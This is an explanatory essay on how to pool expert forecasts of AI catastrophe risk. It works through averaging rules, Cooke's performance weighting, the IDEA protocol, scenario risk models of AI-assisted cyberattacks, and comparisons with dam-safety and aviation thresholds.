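A test of past forecasts can show which experts deserve more trust, but an organisation that consults 30 experts usually has to act on a single answer. *Pooling* means combining several experts' judgments into one. The same ten estimates can produce a 1% or a 7% chance of catastrophe, depending on the formula used to pool them.

Pooling makes sense only for probabilities or for quantities with units, such as deaths or dollars. Suppose three experts score a hazard 6, 7 and 9 out of 10. The mean is 7.3, the median is 7, and the geometric mean (the cube root of the three scores multiplied together) is 7.2. Because the scores have no unit, no future event could show which is closest to the truth. Adjusting for strict raters or giving more weight to experts with good records won't solve this problem.

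### One dissenter among ten

Suppose ten experts estimate the probability that an AI-designed pathogen kills more than a million people by the end of 2031. Nine say 1% and one says 60%. The mean is 6.9% and the median is 1%.

Another common rule is the geometric mean of the odds. It converts each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), so 1% becomes 1/99 and 60% becomes 1.5. It then multiplies the ten odds together, takes the tenth root and converts the result back to a probability:

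pooled odds = (1/99)^0.9 × 1.5^0.1 = 0.0167

pooled probability = 0.0167 ÷ 1.0167 = 1.6%

The rules differ most in how they respond to the dissenter:

| Rule | Dissenter says 6% | Dissenter says 60% | Dissenter says 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5% | 6.9% | 10.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.2% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Trimmed mean (drops the highest and lowest answers) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

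The mean suits a panel whose members hold rival theories when nobody can tell which theory is right. Using it amounts to picking an expert at random and believing her. The mean is also the natural choice for a budget based on expected harm. If the pandemic would cost $100 billion, the mean implies an expected cost of $6.9 billion and the median $1 billion. But one person can change the mean greatly. If the dissenter typed 60 but meant 6, the typo more than quadrupled the panel's estimate.

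The median is safer if some answers are likely to be typos or misreadings. Using it means assuming that the middle of the panel is about right. But as with severity levels, it can hide a large worried minority. If four of the ten experts said 60%, the median would still be 1%.

The geometric mean of odds is easiest to defend when the experts have all seen the same evidence and differ only through random errors in weighing it. It also gives the same result whether the analyst pools before or after the experts update on new evidence. Suppose they learn of a laboratory accident that is three times as likely in a world heading for this catastrophe as in one that isn't. Each expert's odds triple, and so do the pooled odds. With the arithmetic mean of probabilities, the order changes the result. Updating the pooled 6.9% gives 18.2%, but updating each expert's probability and then averaging gives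 10.8%.

Defenders of the mean can reasonably reply that the accident is also evidence for the dissenter's theory, so the analyst should give her more weight afterwards. Adjusting the weights by Bayes' rule gives 18.2% whether the analyst pools the judgments before or after updating on the accident. The inconsistency arises only if the analyst keeps the weights equal after the accident.

The geometric mean of odds works poorly when experts answer 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the pooled probability zero if nobody says 100%, and a panel with both answers has no geometric mean of odds. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) notes that AI researchers' answers to one question about extinction ranged from 0% to 100%. Analysts usually replace the zeros with a small number, but the choice of number affects the result, and few people who answer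 0% have a view on which small number they meant. If one of the nine experts who said 1% had said 0%, replacing it with 0.1% would give a pooled probability of 1.3%, while replacing it with one in a million would give 0.7%.

Pooling quantities involves a similar choice. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that an attack would kill between 10 and 100 people, and another is 90% sure that it would kill between 1,000 and 10,000. Averaging their probabilities gives a wide range with two peaks. Averaging the ends of their ranges on a logarithmic scale gives 100 to 1,000 deaths, though each expert sees at most a 5% chance that the toll would fall in that range. Planners would probably be better off with the first result, which is less tidy but shows that the experts disagree.

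### How much evidence the experts share

None of these rules takes account of whether the experts' evidence overlaps, which can matter more than anything else.

Suppose all ten experts would have said 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, before they studied the subject. Whatever the nine learned cut those odds by a factor of about 5.2, to 1 to 99. Whatever the dissenter learned multiplied them by 28.5, to 1.5 to 1. If every expert has separate evidence, Bayes' rule says to apply all ten factors to the starting odds, and the probability of catastrophe falls to about 1 in 1.9 million. If the nine are all relying on the same reassuring report, its factor should count only once:

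odds = 1/19 × 1/5.2 × 28.5 = 0.29, or a probability of 22%

The ten answers are the same in both cases. Real panels fall in between, since experts on AI read many of the same papers but also have their own experience. An analyst can roughly gauge the overlap by asking each expert which evidence most influenced their estimate.

Overlap also limits what a large panel can achieve. If every pair of experts' errors has the same correlation ρ, the mean of n experts is only as accurate as the mean of this many independent ones:

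effective number of experts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a panel of 30 is about as informative as three independent experts, and no panel can be as informative as more than 3.3. Recruiting people who rely on different evidence will therefore usually help more than recruiting more people.

In an extreme case of overlap, Kauk asked 241 language models for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for AI researchers who had answered the same question. Kauk says the models' answers are not independent judgments and likely echo their training data, including published surveys of experts. That makes their agreement weaker evidence for 10%. If the models'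 errors had a correlation of 0.5, the 241 answers would be worth about two independent ones.

### Extremising and trimming

An average of experts' probabilities can be too close to 50% when the experts have different evidence. If ten people each have a separate reason to think an event is likely, and each says 70%, someone who knew all ten reasons would be more confident than any of them. *Extremising* is meant to correct for this by moving the pooled probability away from 50%. One method raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, 70% becomes 78%.

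The evidence for extremising comes largely from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community. Satopää and colleagues (2014) and Baron and colleagues (2014) both found that extremising made pooled forecasts more accurate. The method should help less when forecasters have already shared their information, because each forecast then reflects most of the available evidence.

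This is weak support for extremising forecasts of AI catastrophes. Researchers could find out how much extremising worked best in the tournament because its questions resolved quickly and often, but they can't do that for events that have never happened. It is also unclear which direction to push the forecast. In the pathogen example, a power of 1.5 pushes the pooled 1.6% away from 50% and down to 0.2%. But if the base rate for such disasters were 0.1%, an average of 1.6% would mean that the experts had found reasons for concern, and combining those reasons should raise the estimate. Pushing the odds away from 0.1% by the same power gives 6.4%. The two results differ by a factor of 30, and choosing between them depends on a base rate that nobody knows.

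Trimmed means drop a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers. Jose and Winkler (2008) tested them on forecasts of economic and business data and found them slightly more accurate than the plain mean and less prone to large errors. They suggest removing 10% to 30% of the forecasts in total. Trimming is sensible for sales figures, where errors in both directions are common and forecasts can soon be checked against the outcome. When most of a panel considers a catastrophe unlikely, the low answers are bunched near zero. Removing them changes almost nothing, while removing the high answers lowers the mean, so trimming nearly always lowers the result. It also discards the opinions that contribute most to expected harm without anyone checking the reasons for them.

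### The gap in surveys of AI researchers

The mean and the median differ widely in real surveys. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, Kauk reports a median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

AI Impacts collected answers for the latest edition in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives the December 2024 figures for the same general question. The table sets them beside the 2023 ones:

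| Survey | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |

The median of researchers' estimates of the danger doubled in about a year, while the mean rose by an eighth. The median may exaggerate the change because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 49% of a group say 10% or more and most of the others say 5%, the median is 5%, but it can jump to 10% if a few people change their minds.

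The share of worried researchers seems to have changed less than the median. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents in the 2022 and 2023 editions gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the wording. In the latest edition, 51% gave at least 10% across three wordings, and 26% gave at least 25%.

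Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% from a December 2024 survey, evidently the same one, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That conclusion is too strong. The researchers disagree about how large the risk is, but a lowest quartile of 1% means that about three-quarters of them put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 1% or more, which most people would consider alarming for any technology.

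These surveys have problems that no pooling rule can fix. Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the latest edition replied, and Portfolio reports that people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published. Wording can matter even more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on how researchers asked. Averaging cancels errors that differ between people, so it can't remove an error that the question causes in everyone who reads it.

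The Delphi study's highest mean probability of catastrophe was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities. If its answers were as skewed as those in the 2023 survey, the median for that risk would be about 7%, and none of the 24 risks would have a median as high as the 10% in the study's headline. With the milder skew of the latest survey, the median for dangerous capabilities would be about 12%. Neither figure is an estimate of the true median, because the Delphi study asked different people about different events than the surveys did. Anyone can calculate the true medians from the data Saeri and colleagues published.

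### Cooke's classical model

The mean and the median both treat experts as equally good. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known alternative, which he calls the *classical model*. It gives more weight to experts who do well on *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts don't.

For each seed question, every expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. The 5th percentile is the number she thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If an expert is well calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true values should fall in her lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

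The *calibration score* measures how well an expert's results fit this pattern. With s for the observed share in each bin and p for the expected share, the discrepancy over N questions is:

discrepancy = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a discrepancy at least this large by chance. The analyst looks up this probability in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

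The *information score* rewards narrow ranges, because an expert can be well calibrated with ranges too wide to be useful. The analyst takes an interval slightly wider than the range of all the experts' answers and compares each expert's distribution with one spread evenly over that interval. If the interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04, while one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

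An expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by her average information score. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight at all. The following invented panel answered 20 seed questions:

| Expert | True values in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated, wide ranges | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 44% |
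| Slightly overconfident | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 55% |
| Very overconfident | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.012 | 1% |

The third expert gives the narrowest ranges but has almost no influence, because the truth fell outside her 90% range eight times instead of the expected two. Narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration, because calibration scores can differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, while information scores usually differ by much less. With a cut-off of 0.05, the first two experts would share all the weight.

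The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' distributions for the questions of real interest. In the usual version, the analyst also chooses the cut-off that gives the pooled forecast the best score on the seed questions.

### Whether performance weights work

Choosing weights and judging them on the same seed questions makes performance weighting look better than it is. Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008. He removed one seed question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights beat equal weights in only 9 of the 14 studies he examined, which could easily be chance. Cooke replied that this test is biased against his method. Removing a question on which an expert did badly raises her weight, and the test then applies that higher weight to her answer to that question.

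*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports a larger test on 33 professional studies. Colson and Cooke repeatedly set the weights using 80% of a study's seed questions and tested them on the other 20%. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would have a probability of about 0.001 if the two methods were equally good.

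However, "beat" here means scoring higher on calibration multiplied by information. On questions that hadn't been used to set the weights, the performance-weighted forecasts were about 75% as well calibrated as the equally weighted ones but about twice as informative. Their combined score was therefore about 1.5 times as high, which is a clear win if the loss of calibration is acceptable. A business choosing between two sites may well prefer a narrower range that is slightly less reliable. A health ministry planning for a pandemic has more to fear from a range that is too narrow, so equal weights might have suited it better.

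Cooke also helped to evaluate his own method. The true answers to the questions a study was commissioned to settle are rarely available, so the evidence shows only that good performance on some seed questions predicts good performance on others in the same study. This is useful, but it leaves open how well the weights work on the study's main questions.

### Seed questions for AI harm

Cooke's studies usually take seed questions from the same field as the real ones. For AI, an analyst could ask about:

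- the total cybercrime losses that the FBI will report for the current year
- the number of software flaws that the US government will add to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities next quarter
- the share of novices who completed a laboratory task with a language model's help in an unpublished trial
- a country's score in the next edition of a published democracy index

The democracy index can make a vague harm measurable. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about authoritarianism using the Economist Intelligence Unit's classification, which currently rates two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The Delphi rubric has no such test for "global democratic collapse". A question about 2040 resolves too late to serve as a seed question, but one about next year's index score would work.

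Seed questions should also cover more than one kind of knowledge. If they covered only cybercrime, the most weight would go to experts who follow crime statistics, who may know nothing about pathogens. But splitting 20 seed questions among five fields leaves four for each, too few to measure anyone's calibration.

The case for using seed questions in forecasts of catastrophe is that overconfidence may be a general habit. An expert whose 90% ranges for fraud losses contain the true value only 60% of the time is probably also too sure of her views on AI takeover. This seems plausible, and it's a good reason to be suspicious of experts who do very badly on seed questions.

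Experts who do well on seed questions may not be able to estimate rare disasters. Seed questions test their 5th and 95th percentiles, while a catastrophe may have a probability of 1% or 0.1%. Suppose an expert gives 1% to each of 20 independent events whose true probability is 3%. There is a 54% chance that none of them happens, compared with 82% if she were right, so 20 questions could hardly expose a threefold error. Catastrophes also have different causes from the events in seed questions. Next year's fraud losses depend mostly on trends that have continued for years, while the chance of an AI takeover depends on what systems that don't exist yet will do.

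A follow-up to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found little relationship between participants' accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of long-run risk. If that holds for other panels, weighting judgments by near-term accuracy won't reliably raise or lower the pooled probability of catastrophe, and would mainly reduce the number of people whose opinions count.

### The IDEA protocol

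Researchers at the University of Melbourne developed the IDEA protocol for running expert panels. The name stands for its four steps: *investigate*, *discuss*, *estimate* and *aggregate*.

Experts first investigate the question and answer it privately, with reasons. For a quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best estimate, and then their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes first discourages people from settling on a best estimate and adding a small margin on either side.

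Experts choose their own confidence levels, so the analyst has to convert their ranges to a common level. Suppose an expert thinks that reported cybercrime losses will be between $22 billion and $34 billion, with a best estimate of $26 billion, and is 70% confident in this range. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90/70, which gives $20.9 billion to $36.3 billion. The method is rough because it assumes that the expert's uncertainty spreads out evenly.

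A facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers without names and leads a discussion, in person or remotely, to clear up ambiguities and test the reasoning. The experts don't have to agree. Afterwards each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the analyst pools these estimates, using either equal weights or weights based on performance on seed questions.

Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol by asking 76 people to predict 14 measurements and events on the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly assigned the participants to eight groups and scored the answers once the outcomes were known. Group averages almost always scored better than individual answers, and discussion improved both. As in Cooke's studies, the outcomes were things scientists regularly measure, so the result applies more easily to fraud losses than to human extinction.

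IDEA differs from a standard Delphi round mainly in letting experts question one another. Participants in the Delphi study could only edit their own answers and comments, so it remained unclear whether to count absolute or relative harm. An IDEA facilitator could have settled this quickly, and everyone's second estimate would have answered the same question.

Discussion has drawbacks too. A confident or famous speaker can sway a group even if the estimates are private. Discussion is also hard to organize for large panels. In groups of ten, the 272 experts in the Delphi study would have needed 27 or 28 facilitated discussions for each set of risks. After a discussion, group members have more evidence in common, which makes their second estimates less independent than their first, so analysts should keep both sets.

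### A sequence for 30 experts

A panel of 30 is large enough to include several points of view and small enough for real discussion. An organisation that wanted its judgment on a few AI hazards could proceed as follows:

1. Write each question with an outcome, a unit, a deadline and a rule for attributing harm to AI. Test the wording on people outside the panel.
2. Choose the pooling rule and publish it before anyone answers. Otherwise the organisation can pick whichever rule gives the result it prefers.
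3. Recruit experts who rely on different evidence, and include a few experienced forecasters who don't specialise in AI. Ask everyone to name their main sources.
4. Give the panel about 20 seed questions, some with answers that are already known but hard to find and some that will resolve within a year.
5. Collect private first estimates with reasons. Contact anyone whose answer looks like a typo, but change it only if they confirm the mistake.
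6. Split the panel into three groups of ten for discussion. If the groups reach similar estimates separately, one persuasive speaker is unlikely to be the cause.
7. Have the facilitators share any ruling on what a question means with all three groups, then collect private second estimates.
8. Use the equally weighted mean as the main result, because experts on AI hold rival theories and budgets depend on expected harm. Print the median and the individual answers beside it. With 30 experts, one person who moves from 1% to 99% raises the mean by about 3 percentage points, and readers should be able to see that.
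9. Calculate performance weights using 16 of the 20 seed questions and test them on the other four, repeating this for every possible split. Report the weighted result as a second estimate if it beats equal weights on calibration as well as on the combined score.
10. Leave out extremising and trimming unless the panel has a record on similar questions that supports them.
11. Score the remaining seed questions as they resolve, and publish a revised estimate if the weights change much.

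If the ten experts in the pathogen example were part of such a panel, the facilitator's most useful task would be to find out why one of them said 60%. That expert might have misread the question, which would justify correcting her answer, or she might know about an experiment that the other nine haven't heard of, which might change theirs.

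## Estimating harm directly when a ranking is not enough

Any estimate the ten experts agree on covers only one size of disaster. For example, a 2% chance that an AI-designed pathogen kills more than a million people doesn't show how likely it is to kill a thousand.

A company with 200 hazards on its list and time to study 20 needs only a rough ranking. Other decisions require an estimate of harm in real units, such as deaths. A regulator deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release has to compare the estimate with a limit, and a health ministry has to know how many deaths a safeguard would prevent for its price.

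### The exceedance curve

An *exceedance curve* gives, for each size of harm, the probability that the total exceeds it within a stated period. Insurers use such curves for hurricanes and earthquakes. With invented numbers, three points on the curve for AI-designed pathogens might be:

| Deaths | Probability of more deaths than this within five years |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.2% |

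Different people can use different parts of the curve. A hospital planner preparing for 10,000 deaths needs the 1% probability. A regulator who allows at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of more than a million deaths can see that the probability for this hazard is twice that limit.

Subtracting neighbouring points gives the probability of each range. With an assumed typical death toll for each range, anyone can then calculate expected deaths:

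| Deaths within five years | Probability | Assumed typical toll | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 10,000 | 3% | 1,000 | 30 |
| 10,000 to 1 million | 0.8% | 100,000 | 800 |
| More than 1 million | 0.2% | 10 million | 20,000 |

The total is about 20,800, and nearly all of it comes from the 0.2% chance of the worst outcome. A safeguard that halved the probabilities in the first two rows would save about 415 lives on average, while one that halved the probability in the last row would save 10,000.

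A single score would have discarded all of this. Suppose the remaining 96% consists of a 90% chance of no deaths and a 6% chance of up to 100. On the Delphi study's five-point rubric, the hazard's mean severity is then 1.24, close to the lowest possible score. If every "severe" outcome killed 100,000 people, expected deaths from those outcomes would rise from 830 to 3,800, but the score would stay at 1.24 because the "severe" level runs from 100 deaths to a million.

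An organisation can ask experts to estimate each point on the curve and pool the answers like any other probabilities. But few people can tell whether 0.2% or 0.02% is the better estimate for a million deaths by thinking about that outcome alone. It is usually easier to estimate the steps that would lead to it.

### Scenario risk models

A *scenario risk model* splits the path from hazard to harm into steps, estimates each one and combines the estimates. Dam engineers have worked this way for decades. Under the US Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), a team first describes one way a particular dam could fail. For example, water might seep through fractured rock, wash soil out from under the dam and open a channel, until the crest collapses despite attempts to save it. The team then estimates the probability of each event, given that the earlier ones have happened,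 and multiplies the probabilities.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, apply this approach to AI. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management. For deliberate misuse, their models multiply four quantities: how many groups try, how often each group tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a success does. An invented example with three steps, all of which must succeed, looks like this:

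| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 |
| Probability of success | 50% × 40% × 25% = 5% | 60% × 45% × 30% = 8.1% |
| Loss per success | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected loss per year | $20 million | $73 million |

None of the four quantities rises by more than 62%, but together the increases multiply the expected loss by 3.6. An expert who considered only the probability of success would miss more than half of that increase.

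The method has six steps:

1. *Choose the scenarios.* Combining types of attacker, target and method gave 560 possibilities for cyberattacks alone. The team keeps a small set that is plausible, mostly has precedents and includes the main ways in which AI could help.
2. *Split each scenario* into the four quantities, and the probability of success into smaller steps.
3. *Estimate the risk without AI* from historical data and incident reports, then have a specialist review the figures. To test whether reviewers were paying attention, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one of them. He objected to all three.
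4. *Choose an indicator of what AI can do*, usually a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks. The benchmark must still be too hard for the best models, or it can't distinguish between them.
5. *Ask experts how AI changes each quantity.* For about five tasks of increasing difficulty, they consider an AI model for which that task is the hardest it can reliably solve, and estimate the quantity if attackers had that model. The team collects these estimates with the IDEA protocol.
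6. *Simulate the total.* A computer draws a value for each quantity from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times across all the experts.

Steps 4 and 5 let a developer update the estimate when a new model comes out by looking up its benchmark score, without consulting the experts again.

Anyone can do a small version of the simulation by hand. Suppose each of the four quantities in the "With AI" column is equally likely to be half the stated value or one and a half times as large. There are 16 equally likely combinations:

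| Quantities at their higher value | Probability | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 16 | $5 million |
| One | 4 in 16 | $14 million |
| Two | 6 in 16 | $41 million |
| Three | 4 in 16 | $123 million |
| Four | 1 in 16 | $369 million |

The mean is still $73 million, but the median is $41 million, and there is a 31% chance that the expected loss exceeds $100 million. Multiplying uncertain quantities usually produces a lopsided distribution like this one, even if the experts' uncertainty about each quantity is symmetrical.

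These probabilities concern the *average* annual loss, not the loss in any particular year. The SaferAI simulation has the same limitation, because it covers experts' uncertainty about the average but not variation from year to year. That matters little for a fraud that succeeds about 29 times a year, but for a rare and very costly attack, the loss in a given year can be far from the average. An exceedance curve for actual losses needs a second layer of simulation that draws the number and size of successful attacks. Murray and colleagues list this as a possible extension.

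They also don't claim that the method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption to the job market. It may be more honest to map these harms without numbers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces paths from hazard to harm for six risks, including gradual loss of control over AI, but doesn't estimate their probability. People can't use such a map to set a budget, but it can help them find where a safeguard would break the path.

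### Results from nine models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to build nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack, with harm measured in dollars. The team approached 43 specialists, but only nine took part, and they worked on just one of the models. That model had ten quantities to estimate at each of five levels of AI ability, so a complete set was 50 estimates per person, each with a range and reasons. For the other eight models, the team had a language model play five different experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

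The estimated risk was higher with the AI available in October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. None of the four quantities explained the increase in all seven. AI seemed to help attackers make more attempts in some scenarios and do better with each attempt in others.

In the other two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The language model's explanation was that current tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, and cutting off the high end of a range lowers its mean. Part of the apparent reduction therefore comes from how the language model expressed uncertainty.

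On the one scenario that both humans and the language model estimated, their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the language model's estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the language model's. If the humans are right, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

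The human estimates weren't obviously right, however. One person estimated a quantity with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the earlier figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues describe the results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Little other work exists to compare these results with. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, outlines only two proposed methods, SaferAI's and one that uses a network of linked probabilities to set risk thresholds.

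### Harms without natural units

Deaths and dollars are poor measures of the harm when a government uses AI to watch its citizens or an employer's software rejects people because of their ethnicity. For such harms, researchers can ask people to make comparisons.

In a *paired comparison*, a judge reads descriptions of two harms and picks the worse one. Judges don't give numbers, so it makes no difference if some of them like high ones. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone worked out how to turn such choices into positions on a line. He assumed that a judge's impression of each harm varies along a bell curve. The further apart two harms are on the line, the less their curves overlap and the more consistently judges pick the same one. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952, with a simpler formula:

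probability that a judge picks A over B = a ÷ (a + b)

Here a and b are positive numbers representing the two harms' positions. Suppose 100 judges compare a leak of medical records, biased hiring software and a faked video of a local politician. Eighty judges pick the leak over the software, so the leak's number is four times the software's. Sixty pick the software over the video, so the software's number is one and a half times the video's. If the video's number is 1, the software's is 1.5 and the leak's is 6.

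The model then predicts that about 86 in 100 judges (6 ÷ 7) will pick the leak over the video. If only 55 do, the three harms don't fit on one line, perhaps because judges think about privacy in one comparison and democracy in another. Rating scales don't have this check built in.

Paired comparisons give harms relative positions based on how consistently people choose one as worse than another, so a value of 6 doesn't mean that the leak does six times as much harm as the video. Almost everyone would pick 101 deaths as worse than 100, so the model would place these two harms far apart, although they are nearly equal. Adding harms with known units can make the positions more informative. If most judges place the leak above an accident that kills 10 people and below one that kills 100, a reader has a rough idea of its size.

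*Swing weighting* yields an exchange rate. An analyst sets a range for each kind of harm and asks which one the respondent would most like to move from its worst value to its best. That change, or "swing", gets 100 points, and the respondent rates the others against it:

| Swing | Points |
|---|---|
| From 1,000 deaths to none | 100 |
| From $10 billion in losses to none | 50 |
| From 10 million leaked medical records to none | 20 |

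These answers equate $10 billion with 500 deaths, or $20 million per death. They equate the leak with 200 deaths, which is $4 billion, or $400 per record. This assumes that every death, dollar and record within a range counts equally. Respondents can look at these rates and change their answers if they disagree, whereas nobody was asked about the $10,000 to $1 million per death that the Delphi rubric implied.

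The resulting trade-offs can depend too much on the ranges. If the range for losses ended at $1 billion instead of $10 billion, the 50 points should fall to 5. But Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in 1993 that people adjust their points too little when ranges change. A respondent who still gave 50 points would be valuing a death at only $2 million.

AI experts have no special authority on how many lives a million people's privacy is worth. An organisation should probably put such questions to the public, or to the officials responsible for the decision, and ask the experts only how likely each harm is.

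### Is a 10% chance of catastrophe intolerable?

Saeri and colleagues claim that many frameworks would find such a risk intolerable, and they cite dam-safety guidelines from two US agencies, the Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers. The Bureau of Reclamation says it uses the same basic thresholds as the other federal agencies that oversee dam safety, so the two citations are weak evidence about "many" frameworks.

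The Bureau's threshold depends on how many people a dam failure would kill:

| Deaths if the dam fails | Threshold for the annual probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 million |

For dam failures that would kill between 10 and 1,000 people, the threshold corresponds to 0.001 expected deaths a year. The threshold probability stops falling at 1 in a million because the Bureau considers it uneconomical to spend money on smaller risks while other dams are more likely to fail.

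A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year. That would be about 21,000 times the threshold for a dam whose failure would kill a million people, so the claim could hold even if the panel's figure were badly wrong. If only a hundredth of the 10% were the chance of a million deaths, and the rest were the chance of financial or political harm, the risk would still be about 200 times the threshold. The invented pathogen hazard, with its mean severity of 1.24, would be 400 times the threshold.

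Saeri and colleagues' conclusion is therefore hard to dismiss for hazards that could plausibly kill a million people, such as AI-assisted weapons. It is much weaker for hazards such as false information, where experts may have been thinking almost entirely about financial losses or damage to democracy. The Bureau has no numerical criteria for deciding when to reduce the risk of these or other harms that don't involve deaths. It began to consider incidents without deaths more directly after the 2017 spillway incident at Oroville Dam in California, which led to the evacuation of more than 180,000 people and over $1 billion in reconstruction costs.

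The thresholds also apply to one facility at a time, while the panel rated whole categories of hazard worldwide. The Bureau is responsible for 360 dams and dikes. If each were a separate facility exactly at the 1-in-10,000 threshold, and failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure in five years would be about 16%. A panel asked about "dam failure" could therefore correctly answer 16% even if every dam met the guidelines, as long as no failure would kill more than ten people.

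Aviation uses another unit, the flight hour. Murray and colleagues note that the US regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. A limit for AI could be set per model, per company or per year of worldwide use, and it has little meaning until someone chooses the unit.

The reasoning behind the dam thresholds doesn't transfer easily either. The Bureau justifies its 1 in 10,000 threshold partly by comparing it with an average American's chance of dying in a given year, about 0.9%, so someone living below a dam at that threshold faces only slightly more risk than anyone else. A 2.1% annual chance of a million deaths, spread evenly over eight billion people, adds only about 1 in 400,000 to each person's annual risk, which looks tolerable by that standard. An argument against accepting it has to be based on the size of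 the disaster, as the Bureau's stricter thresholds for deadlier failures are.

"Intolerable" is also a stronger word than the Bureau's guidelines support. The Bureau says the guidelines are not a broader claim about what risk society should accept. There is a stronger case for work to reduce or better understand the risk from a dam above the threshold, and when confidence in the estimate is low, the Bureau starts by trying to understand the risk better. Engineers can also recommend no further action for such a dam if they make a well-founded written case. By these standards, confidence in the panel's averages would surely be low, because AI has never caused a catastrophe of this kind, whereas the Bureau's usual method for estimating deaths draws on about 60 past cases. Saeri and colleagues describe their own 10% line as "not an objective threshold".

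A fair test would be to ask experts about deaths separately and compare their answers with a limit set for AI in advance. Murray and colleagues describe how to apply such a limit to a single scenario. Suppose officials allow a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that AI misuse kills more than 1,000 people, and one scenario accounts for a fifth of that risk. Its share of the limit is 1 in 50,000 each year, and the developer can work out which safeguards would keep the scenario's risk below that.

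### Precision, tails, missing steps and cost

Critics of quantitative models worry about false precision. An estimate of $73 million a year looks more exact than a score of 6.8, so people may trust it too much. Murray and colleagues reply that numbers make mistakes easier to find. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in losses and the recorded losses don't change, its builders have to review their estimates, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is compatible with almost any outcome. This reply works well for common crimes with consistent records, but it hardly helps with disasters that may not happen for decades. Dam engineers guard against false precision more generally by never acting on the number alone. They must reconcile it in writing with the dam's design, condition and performance.

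The tail of the curve is a harder problem, because expected harm can depend almost entirely on events that nobody has observed. In the pathogen example, nearly all of the 20,800 expected deaths came from assuming that the worst outcomes would kill 10 million people. Assuming 2 million instead would give about 4,800 expected deaths, and assuming 500 million would give about a million, with the same three points on the curve.

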